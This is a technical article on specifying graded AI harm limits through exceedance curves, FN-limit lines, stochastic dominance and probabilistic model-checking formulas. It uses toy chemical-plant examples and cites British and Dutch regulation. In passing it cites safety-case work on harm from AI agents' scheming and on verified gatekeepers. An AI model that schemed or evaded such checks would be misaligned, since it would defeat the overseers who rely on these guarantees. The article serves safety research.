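# Exceedance-curve and stochastic-dominance constraints as graded harm specifications

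## Harm as a probability distribution, and the models a verifier works on

A graded harm specification is a requirement that allows a system to cause small harms more often than large ones. For a chemical plant run by an AI agent, it might allow a minor gas release on one day in a hundred but an explosion on no more than one day in ten thousand. Harm is then a random quantity, and the specification limits its probability distribution, especially the upper tail, where the rare and severe outcomes lie. The limits can take several forms: a curve that sets a maximum probability for each severity, a short list of severity tiers with a probability limit for each, a cap on the average of the worst outcomes, or a benchmark distribution that the system must not be worse than. The curves come from safety engineering and the benchmark comparisons from economics and finance. Methods for checking whether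 a system meets these limits come largely from probabilistic verification, a branch of computer science concerned with proving statements about systems with random behaviour.

### Why one number is not enough

Much work on AI safety sets a single limit on "the probability of harm". In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), a filter rejects any candidate action whose estimated probability of violating a safety constraint is too high. Every violation counts as harm, so harm is a yes-or-no event. Under a limit of 1 in 1,000 per run, a plant that bruises a worker's hand once in 2,000 runs passes, and so does a plant that kills the whole shift just as often. A regulator could tighten the limit to 1 in 10 million to prevent the deaths, but that limit would also apply to bruises, and few useful machines could meet it.

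Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, can also ignore how large a harm is once it counts as unacceptable. A worked example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes the claim that harms without human malice have a probability below 1 in 20,000. The example then splits this allowance equally by cause, with 1 in 40,000 for harms from an AI agent's scheming and 1 in 40,000 for harms from mistakes, regardless of the size of those harms.

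The threshold for "unacceptable" or "severe" is also often unclear. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers found no formal definition of severe harm in the safety case, though they would expect an automotive safety case to include an injury severity scale. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one frontier developer's framework a score of 0% on whether it states risk tolerance as a quantified severity times a quantified probability.

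The sum of that product over all outcomes is the mean, and a limit on the mean is the obvious alternative to a graded limit. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use expected harm as the basic quantity for misuse of AI in cyberattacks and biology. For each attack pathway, they multiply the number of attempts per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the average harm per success. The mean does respond to severity, but it counts a thousand harms of severity 1 the same as one harm of severity 1,000. A developer can therefore offset a higher risk of disaster by preventing minor accidents, and still meet the limit.

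Defenders of the mean can reasonably argue that if disasters are bad out of proportion to their nominal size, the severity scale is wrong and should give them larger numbers. This works if people can agree on the numbers. A graded limit needs less agreement, because people must decide how often each severity may occur but not how many broken arms equal one death. However, it may reject a system whose total harm is low on any sensible weighting.

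### The guaranteed-safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee comes from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides evidence that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. At best, this evidence is a proof that outsiders can audit.

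As part of this proposal, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that society could set graded limits by mandating a maximum yearly frequency for adverse events of each magnitude, which they call a societal risk curve. Formally, their specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model, and the system passes if the number lies in a permissible set. They suggest writing specifications either in PCTL, a logic for statements such as "the probability of reaching an explosion within 100 steps is at most 0.0001", or as a set of linear inequalities on reachability probabilities, all of which must hold. A graded limit fits the second form readily, with one inequality for each severity. They also rule out specifications that rest on unbounded evaluations of the world's state, because it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely and then stop optimising.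 Exceedance probabilities satisfy that rule on any severity scale because they always lie between 0 and 1.

The work has since changed direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) supports it through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes one of the projects, which applies PRISM, a software toolset for verifying probabilistic models, to AI in business processes. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models had improved so fast that training specialised ones was no longer worth the money. His successor, Nora Ammann, set out the new course in May 2026. She reports in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million has moved to tools for modelling and proof, and that timely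 international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027. The specifications it aims to support include an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing, which by itself is again a single limit.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current techniques cannot give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. Proofs about ordinary software, however, have advanced quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that AI agents wrote 5.3 million lines in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to show that the messaging app's compiled encryption code matches its specification. The engineers concluded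 that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Their theorem concerns the exact correctness of a program. A theorem about harm also needs a model of the plant and its workers, and someone must decide which probabilities to tolerate.

### Harm and its exceedance curve

Let H be the total severity of harm in one run of the system over a stated time horizon, with larger values worse. H is random because the same system in the same plant can cause little harm in one run and severe harm in another. For each severity x, the exceedance curve of H gives the probability P(H ≥ x) that a run causes harm x or more.

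TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the example of a facility that can have at most one of two accidents in a year. One kills 10 people and has probability 0.01, and the other kills 100 and has probability 0.001. Building the curve means first calculating the probability of a year with no accident, 1 − 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.989, and then adding up probabilities from the worst outcome downwards.

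| Deaths in the year, x | Probability of exactly x | Probability of x or more |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| 0 | 0.989 | 1.000 |

The curve equals 0.011 for 0 < x ≤ 10, 0.001 for 10 < x ≤ 100, and 0 for x > 100. An exceedance curve can never rise as x increases, because every run with harm of at least 100 also has harm of at least 10.

The area under the curve equals the mean. Here the area is made up of two blocks, one 10 wide and 0.011 high and the other 90 wide and 0.001 high, so the mean is 0.11 + 0.09 = 0.2 deaths per year. Adding severity times probability gives the same figure, 10 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.001 = 0.2. The curve therefore determines the mean, and it also shows how the harm is spread across severities. Engineers usually plot it with logarithmic scales on both axes so that common and very rare events fit on one page, but the visible area on such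 a plot does not represent the mean.

The choice between P(H > n) and P(H ≥ n) matters where the curve jumps. TU Delft plots the probability of more than n deaths, so its curve is 0.001 at n = 10, whereas P(H ≥ 10) is 0.011. P(H ≥ n) is the natural choice for tiers such as "ten deaths or more".

### Probability per run and frequency per year

A probability of harm means little without the length of the run it covers. If an agent takes a harmful action with probability h at each step, independently of the other steps, the probability of at least one harmful action in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses this formula for autonomous agents. With h = 0.0001, the probability is 0.00995 for 100 steps and 0.095 for 1,000 steps. It grows slightly less than proportionally with T, although the paper describes the growth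 as super-linear, because a run with several harmful actions counts only once and such runs become more common as T increases.

Safety engineers often state limits as frequencies per year, which are not probabilities. If a plant does one run per day and each run has probability 0.01 of causing some harm, the expected frequency is 3.65 harmful runs per year, which exceeds 1 and so cannot be a probability. The probability of at least one harmful run in the year is 1 − 0.99^365, or about 0.97. For an event with probability 0.0001 per run, the two figures almost agree, at 0.0365 and 0.0358. Confusing them therefore matters much more for minor harms, which tend to be frequent, than for disasters, which are rare.

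A limit on harm per run also doesn't determine the harm over a year. Ten runs with harm 10 each add up to 100, though no single run comes near that total. Expected harms add, so a mean per run can be converted to a yearly mean by multiplying by the number of runs, as Anterola and colleagues do with their attempts-per-year factor. Tail probabilities can't be converted this way, because the distribution of the yearly total depends on the whole distribution per run and on whether bad runs cluster.

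The gap between a run and a deployment also affects testing. If a behaviour occurs once in a million requests on average, a test with 10,000 requests will miss it 99 times in 100, while a service that handles a billion requests will produce about a thousand cases. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each test query draws out a bad behaviour. The largest probability grew predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many queries.

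### Markov chains, decision processes and policies

To compute P(H ≥ x), a verifier needs a world model with explicit probabilities. The simplest standard kind is a Markov chain, which has a set of states and a fixed probability for each move from one state to the next. These probabilities depend only on the current state, and the model leaves no choices open.

A toy version of the plant has three states: normal, strained and stopped. Each step lasts an hour. In the normal state, the pressure rises with probability 0.01 and the plant becomes strained; otherwise it stays normal. In the strained state, the AI agent can either vent some gas or hold the pressure. Venting causes harm 1 and returns the plant to normal. Holding has a 0.995 probability of returning the plant to normal without harm and a 0.005 probability of bursting a vessel. A burst causes harm 100 and stops the plant permanently.

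This model is a Markov decision process (MDP) because the agent has a choice. A policy is a rule for making the choices. It may use memory, as in "vent the first time and hold after that", and it may choose at random. Once the policy is fixed, only chance remains, so the plant and policy together behave as a Markov chain, whose states must include the policy's memory. The accumulated harm is the running sum of the harms during a run, and H is its value when the run ends.

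In a four-hour run that starts in the normal state, "always vent" causes harm if the pressure first rises in one of the first three hours, so P(H ≥ 1) = 1 − 0.99³ = 0.0297. Two ventings occur only if the pressure rises in the first hour and again in the third, which has probability 0.0001, so the mean harm is 0.0298. Under "always hold", the probability of any harm is 0.00015 and the mean is 0.0149, but every harmful run is a burst. An agent trained to reduce either the probability of harm or its mean would therefore learn to hold, even though venting never bursts a vessel.

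The world model in Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition is more general than an MDP because it can return a set of probability distributions for each state and action. An MDP is the case where the set contains exactly one distribution and the agent sees the state. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend leaving some human behaviour unspecified, so that the model lists what a worker might do and the verifier must establish the guarantee for every possibility on the list.

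Any probability that a verifier computes holds only relative to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a guarantee proven over n steps carries over to the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a million and a run of 1,000 steps, the probability that the guarantee fails to carry over could be up to about 0.001, ten times a limit of 0.0001 on disasters. The rarest tier therefore requires the most accurate model. Engineers can model a three-state plant by hand, but a model of an open-ended setting would have to come from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents models that agents learn and verifiers can analyse as still a research vision, supported by partial results.

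### The running example: a benchmark and three systems

The numerical example from here on uses invented figures. The total harm of a run can be 0 (none), 1 (a minor injury), 10 (a serious accident) or 100 (a disaster). The benchmark Y is a fixed harm distribution that represents what society is willing to accept. Its exceedance probabilities are 0.01 at severity 1, 0.001 at severity 10 and 0.0001 at severity 100, so the probability falls tenfold with each tenfold increase in severity. The probabilities of exactly 1, 10 and 100 are therefore 0.009, 0.0009 and 0.0001, and the mean is 0.009 + 0.009 + 0.010 = 0.028.

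System A's exceedance probability is 0.8 times the benchmark's at each of the three harmful severities. System B causes a harm of 10 with probability 0.0018 and no harm otherwise. System C causes a harm of 100 with probability 0.0002 and no harm otherwise.

| | P(H ≥ 1) | P(H ≥ 10) | P(H ≥ 100) | Mean harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark Y | 0.0100 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 | 0.0280 |
| System A | 0.0080 | 0.0008 | 0.00008 | 0.0224 |
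| System B | 0.0018 | 0.0018 | 0 | 0.0180 |
| System C | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0200 |

System B never causes harm of exactly 1, but its entry in the first column is 0.0018 because a harm of 10 is also a harm of 1 or more. All three systems are below the benchmark in both the probability of any harm and the mean, so a regulator using either single-number limit would admit them all. Ranking them by the probability of any harm would put C first, while ranking them by the mean would put B first.

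## A limit line over the whole exceedance curve

A limit line G assigns a maximum exceedance probability to each severity. A system meets the line if

P(H ≥ x) ≤ G(x) for every severity x > 0,

and it fails if its exceedance curve rises above the line at even one severity. In the running example, the benchmark's exceedance probabilities can serve as the line. Dividing a system's exceedance probability by the limit gives the share of the allowance that it uses, and any share above 1 is a violation.

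| | Share used at 1 | Share used at 10 | Share used at 100 | Largest share | Mean harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.0224 |
| System B | 0.18 | 1.80 | 0 | 1.80 | 0.0180 |
| System C | 0.02 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.0200 |

System A passes. System B fails because serious accidents are 1.8 times as likely as the line allows, and system C fails because disasters are twice as likely as it allows. Yet B and C both cause less harm on average than A. Critics of limit lines have objected to this kind of verdict since the 1990s. The verdict against C is easier to defend than the one against B.

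### Base point, slope and cut-offs

The limits in the running example all satisfy G(x) = 0.01/x. They belong to the most common family of limit lines,

G(x) = C / x^a.

Taking logarithms gives log G(x) = log C − a log x, so the graph is a straight line on logarithmic axes. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, from the same textbook as the chapter on risk curves, defines such a criterion by its base point, slope and cut-offs.

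The base point C is the limit at severity 1. The slope, −a, determines how much rarer a larger harm must be. With a = 1, a harm ten times as large must be ten times as rare, and with a = 2 it must be a hundred times as rare. TU Delft calls the line risk-neutral when a = 1 and risk-averse when a = 2.

A cut-off in severity sets G to zero above some value M, which forbids any harm greater than M, however unlikely. A cut-off in probability can instead loosen the limit, by making the line level off at a floor of, say, one in a million.

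The slope matters most for harms that nobody has yet observed. Düzgün's *F-N Curves, Social Aspects and Risk Acceptability* gives the slopes of landslide death curves for eight countries, from −0.53 in Japan to −1.99 in Italy. Five of the eight are flatter than −1. A straight curve that is flatter than the limit line must cross it at some severity, however far below the line the curve starts. A regulator who checked only the frequent, minor harms would miss the crossing.

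### British and Dutch criteria for fatal accidents

Regulators of hazardous industry have for decades used limit lines on FN-curves, which plot the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's national regulator of workplace safety, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE derived this criterion from the risk around the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements. It presents the figure as a guideline and admits that the FN method has drawbacks.

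This is a single point, so drawing a line through it requires a slope. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, advised inspectors of major-hazard sites and assumed a slope of −1. The line is therefore 0.01/x, since 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01. It has the same base point and slope as the running example, but it limits frequencies per year rather than probabilities per run.

The Dutch criterion is steeper. The decree *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (Staatsblad, 2004) gives reference values for each establishment of 10⁻⁵ per year for 10 or more deaths, 10⁻⁷ for 100 or more and 10⁻⁹ for 1,000 or more. All three lie on the curve 0.001/x², where x is the number of deaths.

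| Deaths, x | British line, 0.01/x per year | Dutch line, 0.001/x² per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The two lines differ in legal force as well as in height. Risks above the British line are intolerable, and operators below it must still reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Under the Dutch decree, an authority granting a permit had to compare the site's risk with the reference values and give its reasons, but it could approve a site that exceeded them. The decree set binding limits only on the risk to an individual. For homes and schools near a new site, that limit was one in a million per year.

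Dutch policy has since moved away from the limit line. NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* explains that, under the newer Environment and Planning Act, "attention areas" for fire, explosion and toxic clouds replace the group risk test. Some authorities have kept the older test. For example, Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Overzicht van de veranderingen tussen de huidige en toekomstige beleidsregels externe veiligheid* shows that the province's future rules include the definition of group risk and a reference value.

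### The effective limit

A regulator can choose any function as G, even one that rises in places, but the rises have no effect. Suppose G is 0.001 at severity 10 and 0.005 at severity 100. Because an exceedance curve never rises, P(H ≥ 100) ≤ P(H ≥ 10) ≤ 0.001, and no system that meets the line can use the allowance of 0.005. In general, for every y ≤ x,

P(H ≥ x) ≤ P(H ≥ y) ≤ G(y).

The effective limit at x, written G*(x), is therefore the smallest value that G takes at or below x (or 1, if that value is greater than 1). A strict limit on small harms also restricts all larger harms. If the regulator in the running example cut the limit on minor injuries from 0.01 to 0.0005, the effective limit on serious accidents would fall from 0.001 to 0.0005, even though the stated limit on serious accidents would still be 0.001.

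### Why a limit line is a first-order dominance constraint

A first-order dominance constraint requires P(H ≥ x) ≤ P(Y ≥ x) for every severity x, where Y is a benchmark distribution. Any such constraint is a limit line, with G(x) = P(Y ≥ x).

To prove the converse, we construct a benchmark whose exceedance curve is a given limit line G*. Let U be a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, and let Y be the largest severity x at which G*(x) ≥ U, or zero if there is none. Because G* never rises, Y ≥ x exactly when U ≤ G*(x), so P(Y ≥ x) = P(U ≤ G*(x)) = G*(x). A system therefore meets the limit line exactly when it meets the dominance constraint with benchmark Y.

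The proof requires that wherever G* drops suddenly, it takes the higher value at the severity where the drop occurs, as every curve of the form P(Y ≥ x) does. Continuous lines such as C/x^a satisfy this condition, and a scale with finitely many severities doesn't need it.

For the line 0.01/x on a scale whose smallest harm is 1, the construction gives Y = 0 when U is above 0.01 and Y = 0.01/U otherwise. A draw of U = 0.002, for example, gives a harm of 5. Rounding each harm down to 1, 10 or 100 gives the running example's benchmark.

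Because of this equivalence, a regulator can set the same limit either by drawing a line or by naming a risk that society already accepts and requiring new systems to be no worse at any severity. HSE's use of Canvey Island resembles the second approach, though it fixed only one point on the curve.

The line 0.01/x approaches zero without reaching it, so its benchmark can produce harm of any finite size. If the line instead levels off at one in a million, P(Y ≥ x) is at least one in a million for every x, which is possible only if Y is infinite with that probability. A regulator who chooses such a floor accepts harm of unlimited size once in a million runs. If the harm scale has a worst value, the benchmark places this probability there instead.

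### How much expected harm a line permits

The area under an exceedance curve is the mean, so the area under the limit line is an upper bound on the mean of any system that meets it. Take a line of slope −1 on a scale whose smallest harm is 1 and whose largest is M. The exceedance curve can be as high as C between 0 and 1, and as high as C/x between 1 and M. Beyond M it is zero. Hence

E[H] ≤ C + ∫₁ᴹ (C/x) dx = C(1 + ln M).

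With C = 0.01, the bound on the mean is 0.056 when the largest possible harm is 100, 0.079 when it is 1,000, and 0.148 when it is a million. Each tenfold increase in the largest possible harm adds 0.023, and if there is no largest harm, there is no bound. The benchmark in the running example has a mean of only 0.028 because it allows three sizes of harm, so its stepped curve lies below the smooth line almost everywhere.

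If a system has a single possible accident, which causes harm M with probability C/M, its curve touches the line at one point and its mean harm is C for any M. This is the sense in which a slope of −1 is risk-neutral. *F-N Criterion lines*, by the engineering consultant Høj, compares such systems, which have a mean of 0.01 deaths when C = 0.01, with one whose curve touches the line at every whole number of deaths. That system has a mean of 0.075 deaths, which matches the sum 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000). All these systems are just tolerable, though the last causes 7.5 times as many deaths on average as the others.

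Steeper lines limit the mean even if there is no largest harm. For any a above 1, the mean cannot exceed C × a/(a − 1), which is 2C for the Dutch slope of −2.

### The objection of Evans and Verlander

In the best-known critique of limit lines, *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) argue that the lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, summarise the argument using an intolerability measure v, the largest ratio of a system's curve to the line. A system is tolerable if v is at most 1. For systems A, B and C, v is the "largest share" in the table above.

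The objection is that v is unreasonable because it depends only on the worst point of the curve. System B never causes a disaster and uses less than a fifth of its allowance for harms of severity 1 or more, but neither fact can offset its excess at severity 10. In decision theory, this is a minimax rule, under which only an option's worst feature counts.

The charge of inconsistency concerns how a regulator judges two systems together. Evans and Verlander require that if two systems are each just tolerable, their combination should be just tolerable against the sum of their limits. Their counterexample uses the line 1/n, where n is the number of deaths. One system has 0.1 accidents per year, each killing 10 people, and the other has 0.01 accidents per year, each killing 100. Both systems touch the line, since 1/10 = 0.1 and 1/100 = 0.01.

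| | Frequency of 10 or more deaths | Frequency of 100 or more deaths | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-death system | 0.10 (limit 0.10) | 0 (limit 0.01) | 1 |
| Hundred-death system | 0.01 (limit 0.10) | 0.01 (limit 0.01) | 1 |
| Both together | 0.11 (limit 0.20) | 0.01 (limit 0.02) | 0.55 |

The combined system scores 0.55, but consistency requires 1. If both accident frequencies rise by 10%, each system has v = 1.1 and is intolerable. Together they have 0.121 accidents per year with 10 or more deaths, against a limit of 0.2, so v = 0.605 and the combination is tolerable. A regulator who applied the rule literally would close both plants if they had separate owners and approve them if the owners merged.

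As an alternative, Evans and Verlander propose minimising expected disutility. The regulator assigns each size of accident a disutility, a number for how bad it is, then multiplies by the frequency and adds up the results. These totals can be added across systems, so the inconsistency disappears. If disutility is the number of deaths, each of the original systems scores 1 per year against a limit of 1, and together they score 2 against a limit of 2. After the 10% increase, each scores 1.1 and the pair scores 2.2, so they fail both separately and together.

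Disutility can also express a special aversion to disasters if it rises faster than the number of deaths. If the disutility of n deaths is n^a, an accident that kills n people with frequency C/n^a has an expected disutility of C for every n. Høj uses this link between slope and disutility to argue that steep lines imply absurd valuations. If one death is valued at 7 million Swiss francs, a slope of −2 adds about 69 billion francs to the cost of an accident with 100 deaths, and nearly 7 trillion to one with 1,000. He recommends estimating the indirect consequences of large accidents explicitly.

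HSE moved some way towards the critics' position. In guidance for inspectors, since withdrawn, it noted that recent research had questioned explicit aversion to large accidents, and it told inspectors to base their judgements on the expected number of deaths. It kept the line of slope −1 only to work out where the boundaries should lie.

### Replies in defence of limit lines

A defender can reply that a limit line was never meant to rank systems or to measure how bad they are. It is a test for acceptance, and passing it guarantees something that no single disutility function can. Let u be any disutility function that never falls as harm increases, with u(0) = 0. On the scale of the running example,

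E[u(H)] = u(1) P(H ≥ 1) + [u(10) − u(1)] P(H ≥ 10) + [u(100) − u(10)] P(H ≥ 100).

Because none of the factors multiplying the probabilities is negative, a system whose exceedance probabilities are all at or below the benchmark's also has an expected disutility at or below the benchmark's, whichever u one chooses. People who disagree about u can therefore still agree that such a system is no worse than the benchmark, whereas Evans and Verlander's rule requires them to settle on one u first.

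Failing the test shows only that some disutility function ranks the system below the benchmark. For system C, that function is an ordinary one. If a minor injury counts as 1 and a serious accident as 10, C is worse than the benchmark for anyone who counts a disaster as more than 180. System B is worse only for someone who thinks a disaster is less than nine times as bad as a serious accident, even if minor injuries count for nothing. Few people would hold that view, so the objection holds for B. A regulator who wants to admit B could switch to second-order dominance, a weaker constraint that ignores such disutility functions.

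When the limits are added, tolerable systems always combine into a tolerable one, because if two curves each stay below their own lines, their sum stays below the sum of the lines. The inconsistency is only that intolerable systems can also combine into a tolerable one, because each has spare allowance where the other exceeds its limit. The same would happen with separate limits on lead and mercury if one factory emitted too much lead and the other too much mercury. Anyone who sets several limits and allows no trade-offs between them must accept this. A regulator that dislikes the result can forbid pooling and hold each plant to its own line.

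### Dividing a limit among many systems

The opposite problem arises if the regulator does not add the limits and instead tests the two original systems as one against 1/n. Their combined frequency of accidents with 10 or more deaths is 0.11, which exceeds the limit of 0.1, so the combined system is intolerable even though each system is tolerable separately. The regulator must therefore decide in advance what counts as one system. HSE applies its criterion to a "single major industrial activity", such as all the chemical units that one company controls on one site, or a whole cross-country pipeline.

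A limit on each site does not cap the national total. If a thousand sites each used the full British allowance, the country could expect an accident with 50 or more deaths every five years. A more careful approach is to set the national line G first and then give each system a share, so that the shares add up to no more than G at every severity. For example, N similar systems could each have the line G/N. Because accident frequencies add across systems, the country meets the national line if every system meets its own.

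TU Delft describes a Dutch method that starts from a national limit on the yearly number of deaths, in which the mean plus k standard deviations may not exceed 100β. Here k expresses aversion to risk, and β depends on how voluntary the activity is. Suppose there are N independent sites, and each has a small probability p per year of an accident that kills n people. The standard deviation of the national total is then about n√(Np). For rare, large accidents it far exceeds the mean, so the limit becomes roughly kn√(Np) ≤ 100β. Solving for p gives

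p ≤ C/n², with C = (100β/k)² / N.

This explains the slope of −2 and shows that each site's allowance is inversely proportional to the number of sites. With β = 0.03, k = 3 and 1,000 sites, C is 0.001, the base point of the Dutch line.

The derivation assumes that sites fail independently. If they don't, dividing by N can allow each site too much risk. Suppose two plants share the Dutch line equally, so that each may kill 10 people with a frequency of 5 in a million per year. If one cause always destroys both plants, 20 people die with that same frequency, but the line allows only 2.5 in a million for 20 deaths. Copies of one AI agent in many plants could all fail because of the same fault. If N copies always fail together and cause equal harm, each copy's base point must be C/N^a instead of C/N. These are equal for a slope of −1, but for a slope of −2 and 100 copies, C/N^a is a hundred times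 smaller.

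## A finite list of severity thresholds

A limit line has a value at every severity, but regulators and verification software usually work with a few tiers. A threshold list is a finite set of limits,

P(H ≥ s_k) ≤ p_k for k = 1, …, n,

and a system must meet all of them. Tiers at severities 1, 10 and 100, taken from the line 0.01/x, have limits of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. In the running example, where harm can only be 0, 1, 10 or 100, this list and the line admit exactly the same systems. But harms add up during a run, and seven minor injuries make a total of 7. Once totals can fall between the tiers, the list is weaker than the line.

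### The list as a logical formula

Verification software needs its requirements in a formal language. The usual one for Markov chains and MDPs is PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), whose basic formula has the form

P≤p [ F φ ].

Here φ is a condition that each state of the model either satisfies or doesn't, and F means "at some point in the run" (many papers write ◇ instead). The formula holds if the probability of reaching a state that satisfies φ is at most p. If every state records the harm accumulated so far, the list becomes

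P≤0.01 [ F harm ≥ 1 ] ∧ P≤0.001 [ F harm ≥ 10 ] ∧ P≤0.0001 [ F harm ≥ 100 ],

where ∧ means "and". This translation works because accumulated harm never falls. A run that reaches harm 10 at some point also ends with harm of at least 10. If later compensation could cancel earlier injuries, these would be two different events.

Cost bounds let the modeller leave the accumulated harm out of the states. PCTL has a step-bounded version of F, in which F≤100 φ means that the run satisfies φ within 100 steps. A cost bound limits the accumulated cost, here the harm, instead of the number of steps. Because such bounds are usually upper bounds, the modeller has to turn the limit round. For whole-number harm, at most 1 run in 1,000 reaches harm 10 exactly when at least 999 in 1,000 finish with harm 9 or less:

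P≥0.999 [ F{harm ≤ 9} end ].

A run that never ends counts as a violation under this version, but with a fixed time horizon every run ends.

In *Robust Probabilistic Model Checking with Continuous Reward Domains*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) study requirements of this kind, written as Pr(R ≤ r*) ≥ α for a total cost or reward R. They object that most existing methods limit only the expected total. In their example, a drone uses 7.51 units of energy per flight on average, but few flights use close to that amount because the distribution has two peaks.

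*The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that accepts both PCTL formulas and cost-bounded properties. If the model leaves choices open, a limit normally counts as satisfied only if it holds under every policy, so the verifier can check the tiers one at a time. Finding a single policy that meets the whole list is harder, because different policies can fail at different tiers. In the four-hour plant model, "always vent" fails the first tier because it causes some harm with probability 0.0297. "Always hold" meets the first two tiers but fails the third because it bursts a vessel with probability 0.00015.

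### The list as a step-shaped limit line

A limit on an exceedance curve at one severity also applies at all higher severities, so the limit at each threshold holds until the next threshold sets a stricter one.

| Severity x | Limit from the list | Limit from the line 0.01/x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ≤ x < 10 | 0.01 | falls from 0.01 towards 0.001 |
| 10 ≤ x < 100 | 0.001 | falls from 0.001 towards 0.0001 |
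| x ≥ 100 | 0.0001 | falls from 0.0001 towards 0 |

The middle column is a limit line with three steps. It is equivalent to the list because each threshold lies at the start of a step, and meeting the limit there ensures that it is met across the rest of the step.

The worst distribution the list allows makes each harm as large as its limit permits. On a whole-number scale with largest harm M, it gives harm 9 with probability 0.009, harm 99 with probability 0.0009 and harm M with probability 0.0001. No system that satisfies the list is more likely than this distribution to reach any given severity, so the list is a first-order dominance constraint with this distribution as its benchmark. With M = 100, the mean is 0.081 + 0.0891 + 0.01 = 0.180, more than six times the mean of the running example's benchmark, which has the same three limits. On a continuous scale there is no single worst distribution,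 because a harm can get ever closer to 10 (9.9, 9.99 and so on) without falling under the stricter limit that starts at 10.

### The gap between thresholds

Suppose system D causes harm of 99 with probability 0.001 and no harm otherwise. Its probabilities of reaching 1 and 10 are both 0.001, and it never reaches 100, so it passes the list. The line allows a probability of only 0.01/99 = 0.000101 at severity 99, and D's probability is 9.9 times that. System C, which causes harm of 100 with probability 0.0002, fails the list, even though D causes almost the same harm five times as often. A developer could exploit this by reducing the severity of disasters from 100 to 99, which would raise the allowed probability tenfold.

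One repair is to give each threshold the line's value at the next threshold up. The limit at severity 1 becomes 0.001 and the limit at 10 becomes 0.0001. For every x from 10 up to 100,

P(H ≥ x) ≤ P(H ≥ 10) ≤ G(100) ≤ G(x),

so any system that passes also meets the line. The top threshold needs a value too. If the largest possible harm is 1,000, the limit at 100 becomes G(1,000) = 0.00001. The repair is safe but strict: system A, which uses only 80% of the line's allowance at each of its three severities, now exceeds the limit eightfold at every threshold.

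The other repair is to add thresholds. With m thresholds per tenfold step, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each is 10^(1/m) times the one before. Just below a threshold, the limit from the previous threshold still applies, and it can exceed the line by a factor of up to 10^(1/m).

| Thresholds per tenfold step, m | Thresholds from 1 to 100 | Largest excess over the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 |
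| 2 | 5 | 3.16 |
| 5 | 11 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 21 | 1.26 |
| 25 | 51 | 1.10 |

Two thresholds per step are enough to catch system D, because the new limit at severity 31.6 is 0.000316. For a slope of −a the factor is 10^(a/m), so steeper lines need more thresholds, and a line as steep as the Dutch one needs twice as many for the same accuracy. For each extra threshold, the verifier must compute another probability and, if it relies on simulated runs, allow for another chance of error.

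A regulator can combine the repairs by setting 25 thresholds per step and limiting each to the line's value at the next threshold. Every system that passes then meets the line, and the list rejects only systems that use more than 91% of the line's allowance somewhere. If harm takes only whole-number values up to 100, a threshold at each value reproduces the line exactly.

### Harm above the top threshold

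The limit of 0.0001 at severity 100 applies equally to a harm of 100 and a harm of a million. A system that causes harm of a million with probability 0.0001 therefore passes, although its mean harm is 100, more than 3,500 times the benchmark's. Adding a tier at 1,000 or 10,000 leaves the same problem above the new tier.

The regulator could forbid any harm above some value M with the formula P≤0 [ F harm > M ]. The verifier must then show that the system can't reach such states, which is feasible for a tank that holds a known amount of gas but rarely for a system in an open-ended setting. A cap on the average of the worst outcomes (CVaR) takes their size into account without forbidding them.

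### Separate limits and a joint limit

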